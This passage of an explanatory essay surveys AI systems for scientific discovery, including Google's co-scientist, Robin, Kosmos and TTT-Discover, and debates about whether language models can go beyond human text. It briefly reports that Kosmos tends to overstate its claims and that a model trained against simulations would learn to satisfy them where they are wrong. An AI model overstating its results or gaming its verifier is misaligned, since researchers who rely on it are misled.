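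Penadés thought that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. The researchers would still have needed experiments, as they acknowledged in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, but they would have followed fewer wrong ideas. Some of the system's other hypotheses also gave the laboratories new lines of research, which is perhaps better evidence of its usefulness, because nobody knew those answers beforehand.

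Gary Peltz, an expert at Stanford, and the co-scientist each chose existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two and the co-scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the co-scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better. If two of the five work, both will be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time.

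People had also narrowed the search by specifying treatments that act on the chemical changes controlling gene activity, according to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. The critic in ArnoldIT objected that researchers had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. If so, the suggestions were less original, but they may still have been better than Peltz's. For leukaemia, scientists picked from the system's list of existing drugs, and those they chose inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory, though many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients.

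### Robin and the return of results

FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, added the missing half of the loop in May 2025. Its system Robin proposes experiments and then uses their results to propose more. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe the steps:

1. A person names a disease. Robin searches the literature, lists ten possible mechanisms and finds a laboratory test for each.
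2. A model compares the mechanisms in pairs and picks one.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs that might act on it, then ranks them in the same way.
4. People choose drugs from the top of the list, run the experiment and upload the data.
5. A data-analysis agent works through the data several times, and Robin looks for conclusions on which the runs agree.
6. Robin suggests follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

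FutureHouse tried Robin on the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and digest waste. One of the first five treatments tested, Y-27632, had this effect. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity, and the results showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In the second round, people tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

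The reasoning resembles Swanson's A-B-C scheme, with the eye disease as A, the digestion of waste as B and the drug as C. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the first lead to a single paper showing that Y-27632 helped retinal cells from human donors engulf material. Swanson had to wait for others to test fish oil, but FutureHouse built Robin, ran both rounds and submitted a paper in two and a half months, according to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*.

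It is hard to say how much the feedback helped. The first round showed that one ROCK blocker worked, and the second found another, which is a small step. Measuring the benefit would require rerunning the second round without the first round's data. The feedback also stayed in Robin's working text and did not change its models' weights.

People chose the disease that Robin worked on, replaced the material it had proposed for the cells to engulf with beads that were easier to get, and told the data-analysis agent what kind of analysis to do. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that this agent relied heavily on prompts written by experts. Rodriques and colleagues therefore understate the human role when they say that Robin supplied the whole intellectual framework and people only carried out the experiments.

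The agent's analysis could also differ greatly from a person's. It calculated that ripasudil had increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and reasonable people make different choices, so an experiment verifies a claim much less cleanly than a proof checker does. Both analyses found that the drug worked, but errors this large could cause a system that compares drugs by effect size to rank them wrongly.

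Outsiders disputed how original the idea was. *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* (Tran) reports that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis. Researchers had proposed ROCK blockers for other retinal diseases by 2017. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed them for dry age-related macular degeneration. It conceded that ripasudil was no "move 37", the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016.

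FutureHouse later narrowed its claims. It announced "a novel treatment" in its 2025 abstract, but the abstract of the version that *Nature* published in May 2026 mentions only promising candidates, as Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) shows. The later version had better evidence, including tests on cells taken directly from human retinas, and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody had given KL001 to people or, to FutureHouse's knowledge, proposed that mechanism, so it seems more original than ripasudil. *Nature* published a paper on the co-scientist the same day. According to Nature Asia's press summary, treatments of this kind still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

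### Kosmos and data that people had already collected

Some of the same researchers released Kosmos in November 2025 through the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and its agents analyse the data and read papers for up to 12 hours. They share what they find through a structured record, which guides the next round of work. Kosmos doesn't request new experiments. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

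To measure Kosmos's accuracy, outside experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Basis of the statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the data | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

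Judging by the percentages, only 19 of the statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate. With so small a sample, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, interpretation is the part closest to discovery. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did badly at it because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. It also tends to overstate its claims.

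A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them will be wrong. Some errors won't matter, but an expert has to find out which ones do, which Mitchener and colleagues say takes a lot of time. Their collaborators estimated that one run did about six months of their own work, but the time saved is useful only if checking the output takes much less than that.

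Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present reproduced results that people had already reached but Kosmos hadn't seen. One of the new discoveries concerned a part of the mouse brain that deteriorates early in ageing. Kosmos found that a family of genes became less active with age in the neurons there. These genes keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell membrane. When the fat reaches the outside, it marks the cell for removal by the brain's immune cells. The researchers who had collected and analysed the data had missed the change in gene activity. The same pattern appeared in another group's mouse data, and a similar one in people with Alzheimer's disease. It would take an experiment to show that this change causes the deterioration.

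### Models of cells and automated laboratories

Researchers at Google and Yale tried to get around the gaps in published text by training a language model, C2S-Scale, on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, written out as a kind of sentence. Many tumours escape the immune system because they don't display the protein fragments that would give them away. In the task quoted by *Google Discovers New Cancer Therapy Pathway*, the model had to find a drug that would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. Google announced that tests on living cells had confirmed the model's prediction.

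This prediction is more demanding than "drug C affects disease B" because it includes a condition about interferon, the sort of qualification that Swanson's pairwise links left out. But people had thought of the condition, and the model searched for a drug to fit it. The result therefore solves a stated problem and is evidence that a model can use biological data to choose which experiment to run. It is still unknown whether the drug helps patients.

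In all these projects, people did the laboratory work, although machines that do it themselves are older than language models. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the robots Adam and Eve were already testing substances on yeast cells in 2008, evaluating the results and choosing what to try next. A language model could in principle give such a robot a much wider choice of questions.

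Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. In July 2026, Google DeepMind itself cautioned that these laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Robots can run experiments overnight, but they can't make cells grow or reactions proceed much faster.

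A robot also won't help if the model ignores its results. Bisht and colleagues describe research by Ríos-García and colleagues in which agents carried out scientific workflows but revised their beliefs only in limited cases. The choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold, the software around the model. This suggests that a better scaffold alone won't be enough to make a model learn from a surprising result.

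### Whether data or thinking is scarce

These systems bear on Cunningham's argument that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments if the subject is simple underneath.

Take a treatment with 20 ingredients, each of which can be present or absent. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible mixtures. If every mixture behaves in its own way, results from some of them say nothing about the others, and the only way to find the best is to test them all. If each ingredient simply adds a fixed amount to the effect, then

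$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if ingredient $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. There are now only 21 unknown numbers, and 21 exact measurements are enough: one with no ingredients and one with each ingredient alone. Someone who guesses this rule can replace more than a million experiments with a calculation.

But argument alone can't show that nature is simple, so that guess has to be tested. A protein, for example, can fold in so many ways that searching them one by one is hopeless, yet the program AlphaFold learned to predict the folded shape of many proteins. The hidden regularity supports the case for thinking, but AlphaFold learned it from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which supports the case for data. In this case, earlier measurements reduced the need for later experiments.

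Kosmos's work includes one case that was limited by a lack of analysis and another that was limited by a lack of data. In the study of ageing brains, the measurements already existed, but nobody had noticed the pattern. In another run, Kosmos examined the brains of mice that cooling had protected from injury. It correctly found that the chemistry of the building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed, and interpreted this as a sign that the cells were recycling old material instead of making new. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made, so further analysis of it could not settle the matter. Cunningham argues more generally that once someone has gathered the documented facts on a question and drawn the right inferences, only new facts can take them further.

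Even in fields that need both thinking and testing, the time and cost of a test determine how much research gains from faster thinking. If each round of research takes time $t$ for thinking and $e$ for testing, a model that reduces $t$ to zero speeds up research by a factor of $(t+e)/e$. The table uses four weeks for the time people now spend thinking per round. This figure, the test times and the prices are all rough assumptions.

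| Field and test | Time per test | Tests for $1 million | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, proof check | 10 seconds | 100 million | about 240,000 times |
| Software, test run | 10 minutes | 10 million | about 4,000 times |
| Biology, experiment on cells | 2 weeks | 200 | 3 times |
| Medicine, small clinical trial | 12 weeks | 1 | 1.3 times |

The first two figures are upper limits that no one will reach, because models also need time to think and some software tests take far longer. For example, an experiment on a new AI model can need a great deal of computing power. The last two figures are closer to real limits. More money can pay for more trials at once, but it can't shorten a 12-week trial to 12 days.

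Better thinking can help medicine more than faster thinking because it reduces the number of trials needed. Under these assumptions, a project that needs ten trials takes 160 weeks. Instant thinking alone would cut that to 120 weeks. If the thinking were also good enough to find the right treatment by the second trial, the project would take 24 weeks. Penadés expected this kind of benefit from the co-scientist, and Peltz's comparison is a very small test of whether the system can provide it.

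Bisht and colleagues want to replace some of the slow tests with scientific simulations, which a model could use as verifiers during training. Calculating whether a material is stable takes hours, while making the material can take months. But the calculation only approximates the real test, and a model trained on it would learn to satisfy the simulation even where it is wrong. They also want a central register of every hypothesis an AI system proposes. If it also recorded the failures, later models could read about at least some of the ideas that didn't work.

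## 2025 and 2026: what training rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, and several people who answered Patel blamed this for the lack of discoveries. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments to test this idea, and others argued that some discoveries are impossible for language models.

### Whether a predictor of human text can go beyond it

The simplest version of the argument is that pretraining penalizes new ideas. Suppose a model is trained in 1985 on thousands of articles about treatments for Raynaud's, none of which mentions fish oil. If the model shifts 10% of its probability to "fish oil" wherever a treatment comes next, the treatments actually named in the articles each become a tenth less likely, and the loss at each of those points rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Training will push that 10% back down, even though the idea is good.

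The usual reply is that people who had new ideas wrote some of the text. Swanson's 1986 article made a new connection, and a model that could work it out from the first half would predict the second half better. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist may report the result of a month's experiments in one line, and a perfect predictor would have to know that result without doing the experiments. So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

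That is true of a perfect predictor, but a real model can reduce its training loss in easier ways. Once somebody publishes a discovery, others repeat it. Many introductions to text mining now mention fish oil and Raynaud's together, so a model can memorise the connection and then gain little from being able to derive it.

Models can nevertheless outperform the people they imitate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained models only on chess games by players rated 1,000 or lower, and the models played at about 1,500. They did this by always choosing a move to which they gave a high probability, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Suppose 30% of weak players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among ten bad ones, 7% each. A model that imitates them faithfully finds the best move 30% of the time, while one that always chooses the most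 popular move finds it every time. This works only if the players make different mistakes, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained little from it.

Cunningham cites work of this kind as an exception to the rule that models trained on human judgement rarely outdo experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper he cites, distinguishes three ways a model can outdo them. It can average out experts' errors, as in chess, or use each expert's knowledge where that expert is strongest. It can also combine what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Only the third would produce a connection like Swanson's. Averaging can't select an answer that no expert gives, and no expert had suggested fish oil before 1986.

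### Good predictions without the law behind them

Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on about 10 million simulated solar systems to predict a planet's next position from its previous ones. Its predictions were almost perfect.

Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

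$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the model had learned something equivalent to Newton's law, a little further training should have taught it to report the force on each planet, but the forces it reported were poor. The formula that best fit them made no physical sense and changed with each sample of solar systems. The researchers also gave three leading language models of the time some of the true forces and asked for the rest. Those models had read Newton's law many times, but their answers didn't follow it either. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa concluded that there was a long way to go even in basic mechanics.

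The experiment is less damning than it sounds. Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing Newton's law, because describing an orbit doesn't require a force. Newton looked for one because he wanted the same law to cover the Moon, the tides and falling bodies. The model was trained only on orbits, and its training didn't reward finding anything more general. A model trained on many kinds of motion might do better. Still, most scientific data is narrow in this way, so good predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned why they are correct.

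*Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested next-token training on small tasks with many right answers. In one task, which resembles finding a connection, the model learns a set of family relationships from examples that name two siblings and then their parent, such as "Ann, Bob, Carol". It must then produce new examples that are true. The score is the share of its outputs that are correct, different from one another and absent from the training text.

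The sensible method is to think of a parent first and then pick two of the children, although the parent comes last in the text. Next-token training allows a shortcut. The model can memorise that Bob tends to follow Ann and then work out their parent, Carol, from the two names, so it isn't trained to start from the parent. Training models to predict several tokens at once removes the shortcut, and a model with 2 billion weights trained this way scored up to about five times as high as with next-token training. Putting random text before the request also produced varied answers. This worked about as well as the usual method of adding randomness to each token, and sometimes better.

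These tasks are tiny, and the gains on ordinary text such as news summaries were small. But the result identifies a more specific fault than training by prediction discouraging novelty. Models learn to predict text in the order it was written, and people who write up a connection between two facts usually put the facts first, although making the connection often has to begin with what links them.

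### How training on human approval narrows output

Developers don't release the raw product of pretraining to most users. They train it on human approval first, and this makes unusual answers rarer still. The training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from the earlier model $\pi_0$. The best possible result for a question $q$ gives each answer $o$ the probability

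$$\pi(o \mid q) \propto \pi_0(o \mid q)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the earlier model gives a conventional idea 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. If raters like the conventional idea slightly more, by 0.2 on the reward scale, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the conventional idea's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The unusual idea then appears only 1.5% of the time, even if no rater thought it was bad.

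In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that models trained on raters' approval handled unfamiliar requests better than models trained only on example answers, but their outputs were much less varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of this lack of variety to the raters, who tend to prefer text that feels familiar even when the alternative is just as good. It proposes asking the model for several answers along with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

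The success of such a simple request suggests that the unusual ideas are still in the model. Approval training probably made good ideas harder to get, but there is a limit to how much it can explain. By 2023, developers had released several models without approval training, and anyone could sample from them as often as they liked, but nobody reported finding many discoveries.

### What checkable answers change

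Cunningham divides language models into two types by what their makers train them against. A knowledge-sharing model learns from human judgement and spreads what experts already know. It is most useful to beginners and to people outside their own field, such as a lawyer with a medical question. There is little point in paying for a hundred more answers after one good one, because the first already contains what an expert would say. A knowledge-creating model learns from tests or measurements of the world, and can keep improving an answer beyond the best that people have done. It may then make sense to use billions of tokens on a single problem.

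He grants that the distinction is one of degree. One of his examples is speeding up a piece of code, where the measure is running time, so a rater's taste doesn't limit the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with the company's standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Cunningham expects most of the value to come from a few dozen deep problems at most, because many practical tasks are versions of the same few problems, such as scheduling jobs. If he is right, a model that improves on the best known method for one of these problems has in effect made thousands of small discoveries at once.

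Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may only bring out abilities that models gained in pretraining, though. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after this training, allowing from one to several hundred attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

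Suppose, for example, that before training a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers its rate on the second to zero, because the model almost never solved the second and so had little to learn from. The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

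Others soon disputed the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right number by bad reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia suspected that the training had been too short. For *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt.

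*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) is the reply most directly relevant to connections. The researchers first taught a model a set of simple operations on text, each with a meaningless name, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model became better at applying three or more in a row, which it hadn't been trained to do. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor ordinary training on correct examples of two in a row had this effect. The experiments on two-step recall had similarly found that a model learns to combine facts when something rewards it for doing so.

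The dispute matters less for discovery than it first appears to, because even if a model learns no new steps, becoming more reliable at the ones it can already take lets it complete proofs it would otherwise almost never finish. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and an untrained model gets each right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{50}$, or about one in 13. Models trained this way later solved open problems that people had worked on for decades.

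This training can't directly reward a good question, and most people who say language models have a permanent limit are talking about coming up with questions and concepts, rather than answers.

### Arguments that language models can't make the leap

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf recalls that he was always top of the class but found as a PhD student that he could invent nothing that wasn't already in a book. He thinks language models are similarly limited to filling gaps in what is known ("manifold filling"), whereas Copernicus went against everything he had been taught. In his view, tests such as *Humanity's Last Exam* don't help because they reward answers that somebody already knows. He would rather measure whether a model challenges what it has learned.

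Wolf's examples are weaker than his complaint. Greek astronomers had proposed a Sun-centred system some 1,800 years before Copernicus, who knew of it as a minority view. Biologists noticed the CRISPR DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments showed that they were part of a bacterial immune system only in 2007. The proposal to edit genes with CRISPR came five years after that, not 25 years as Wolf says. In both cases the innovator had more to build on than Wolf suggests, and a model trained on rejected ideas as well as accepted ones has the same material.

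Wolf thinks a different reward could remove the limit. He also expected models to produce proofs more elegant than any mathematician's, but said in advance that he wouldn't count these as revolutions. In his view, an Einstein of Go would have invented the game. His position is consistent, but almost no scientist meets that standard.

Richard Sutton objects to systems that generate without checking. In June 2026 he described discovery as a cycle of variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Ordinary generative models supply the variation but don't evaluate what they produce, so a good new idea appears and is lost again. He quoted an old referee's joke about work that has novel parts and good parts, but none that are both.

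Sutton counts AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer checks, and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of "true discovery", because a checker or a test can reject their bad attempts. His argument is therefore hardly a case against the systems of 2026, and he doesn't present it as one. It is still unclear how far evaluation can extend beyond such cases. Wen's trained model predicted experimental results better than a panel of experts did, which suggests that evaluation can extend somewhat further and that a language model can do part of it.

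In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, which means guessing a cause that would explain a surprising result, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. He grants that models are good at induction (finding a rule in many cases) and increasingly good at deduction. The title refers to a diagram Einstein drew, in which a thinker jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences.

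Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had shown to one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed equals its response to gravity. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Deduction couldn't help either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy believes that Einstein found his axioms by imagining a person inside a box accelerating through space and realising that the acceleration would feel like gravity. A language model has no such sensations to draw on. Zahavy recommends connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift and seeing what happens.

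He concedes that a model might spot the conflict Einstein started from, between Newton's theory and the theory of electromagnetism, and could plausibly derive the final equations if given the physical assumptions. That leaves one step that he says needs a body, and critics dispute this. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of their objections. Zheng-Xin pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from a hypothetical particle that carries gravity, though Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for. Farmer suggested that a good diagram may be enough to recognise that two quantities are the same.

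Balani and Panda's own counterexample to Zahavy is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that hot bodies exchange energy in fixed units, $E = h\nu$, without needing to imagine any sensations. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements made in Berlin that autumn, and only then introduced the units of energy to justify it. Balani and Panda say instead that he had no data pointing towards his answer and was escaping from a classical formula that predicted infinite energy, but that prediction became famous later. The actual history makes Planck a better counterexample, because a model can fit a curve and then look for a reason.

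They also propose that models lack something else, a physical penalty for errors, without which a system won't give up a rule. They cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks became harder, while the spread of their outputs barely changed. These results are a good reason to distrust a model's confidence, but they don't show that a system needs a physical penalty to abandon a theory. Reinforcement learning also already penalizes errors in the only sense that changes the weights.

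*Abduction Without a Body* (2026) points out that a single documented case can refute a claim that models can never do something, but doesn't show how often they would succeed. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tries to measure the first two: whether a model drops its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and whether it then finds the right one. Several of the fourteen models could do both on a set of 259 problems. But the models were given the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. Zahavy's doubt about that step remains, though his explanation of it looks unconvincing because Einstein had never been in an accelerating box in deep space either.

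Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks language models are held back because they don't take part in scientists' conversations with each other. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains such as Go, mathematics and protein folding, where everyone agrees on the entities and the rules. In other fields, he argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, scientists settle what counts as a result by talking to each other, and invent new language as they go. He recalls BACON, a 1980s program whose admirers said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON had found a pattern in data that people had already cleaned up to fit those laws, while Kepler's work included deciding which observations to trust.

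Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe physicists who explained in 2014 how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. A model that has read the paper, but hasn't heard what specialists say about it in conversation, may take it seriously.

Swanson's work is a good reply to Collins, since he relied entirely on what specialists had published. Collins could answer that Swanson's idea remained a hypothesis until physicians tested it, which supports the view that discoveries need a community to become established. But then the difficulty is in getting discoveries recognized rather than in producing them. Models could also, in principle, have access to scientific conversation, since laboratories can record their meetings and agents increasingly work in the same chat channels as the staff.

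### Models that have read nothing recent

Systems trained on checkable answers have already gone beyond human text by finding proofs that nobody had written. It is harder to test whether pretraining alone can do this, or whether models can produce new concepts, because the training text of current models covers every famous discovery. Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery missing from its training text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly asked whether a model trained only on text through 1911 could come up with general relativity.

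Such models now exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present one with 13 billion weights that learned only from English text published before 1931. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also offers a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computation, so that researchers can tell the effects of old text from those of size. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and compared several models on school science questions:

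| Model | Latest text | Weights | Correct on harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Guessing would score about 25%. Some of the questions presumably assume knowledge or vocabulary that the older texts lack, but a model that does little better than chance on school science won't rediscover Einstein's theory of gravity, and its failure to do so wouldn't be evidence against next-token prediction. The main problem is a shortage of text. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1, the modern model that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, was trained on about 15 trillion, roughly 280 times as many. The old text also contains far less physics than Einstein had read. Almost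 98% of it comes from one collection of library books, papers of the Royal Society make up 0.13%, and all of it is in English, whereas Einstein published in German.

A success would also need careful checking, because later knowledge can leak into the model. Talkie can name the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. Scanned books carry library stamps and modern notes, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction. Later knowledge can also enter when the model is taught to answer questions. Talkie's developers used a modern language model to judge its answers. Luo and colleagues instead built every training answer from the words of a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words, although Claude wrote some of the questions. They then measured how much probability the models assigned to 2,344 dated events. The historical models assigned lower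 probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while Llama assigned similar probabilities to events of all periods, so the cutoffs mostly work.

General relativity is a poor first test because it is a single result and among the hardest in the history of science. A more informative test would use several hundred modest findings from the years just after a model's cutoff, each joining two facts already in the training text. Researchers would mix these with false claims that sound equally plausible and check whether the model rates the true ones higher. Developers have already trained models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight. Researchers could test a model with a 1985 cutoff on Swanson's cases.

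## From mid-2025: fixed weights and no idle thought

In mid-2025 two writers described abilities that people have and models lack. One claim is that a model can't retain what it learns while it works. The other is that it never thinks unless somebody asks it something. Gwern made both claims together, but either could be true without the other. A model could remember every project it had worked on and still do nothing between requests, or it could think between requests and retain none of it.

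### Learning that ends with the conversation

Patel (2025) made the first claim in a June essay about jobs rather than discoveries. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked, but he could not teach a model this way. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes became.

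Models do learn within a conversation. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Programming agents work around this limit by condensing a long session into a summary and continuing from that. Patel found that his agent then often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

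A researcher who has spent months on a problem also knows which approaches failed and roughly why. Gwern knows of nobody with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, who produced a major new idea, and thinks the same inability might be enough to explain the models' failure. But the condition is rare and usually comes from brain damage that affects other abilities too. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist, and his colleagues reported that patients with the condition also had trouble imagining new scenes. The lack of discoveries by people with amnesia is therefore weak evidence that discovery requires forming new memories.

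Developers could keep updating the weights, but training on new material tends to damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and has cofounded a company to build agents that never stop learning. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. In his view, people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thought models were worse at judging their own results and learned less from each one, but were improving at both.

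### Training a model on a single problem

In January 2026 researchers tested directly whether changing the weights during the work helps. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, kept training one of OpenAI's open models while it worked on one problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, repeats four steps:

1. The scaffold picks eight earlier solutions, favouring those that scored well and those it has seldom used.
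2. The model writes 64 programs from each, or 512 in all.
3. A verifier runs the programs and scores the results.
4. The training program shifts the weights towards the best attempts.

After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, the researchers keep the best solution. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong goal for someone who needs only one record-breaking answer. TTT-Discover instead raises

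$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ gives the best attempts more influence. Suppose one version of a model always scores 1, while another scores 2 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.02, so ordinary training prefers the first. With $\beta = 10$, the formula gives them 10 and about 15.4, so TTT-Discover prefers the second.

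One of the test problems, from Paul Erdős, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size, subtracting each number in the second set from each in the first, and counting how often the most common difference occurs. The aim is to keep this count, as a share of $n$, as low as possible when $n$ is large. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results. The table compares TTT-Discover with earlier records and with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without further training.

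| Problem | Best by people | Best by earlier AI | Separate attempts, fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Speed of a program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
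| Programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover set records on four of these five. But on the Erdős problem, the model with fixed weights had already beaten the previous record by making enough attempts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for the chip program. With fixed weights and no earlier solutions to build on, the best program took 5,352 microseconds. Training the weights without earlier solutions reduced this only to 5,274. Building on earlier solutions with fixed weights reduced it to 2,061, about four-fifths of the full method's improvement. Doing both reduced it to 1,203, the only result that beat the best human program.

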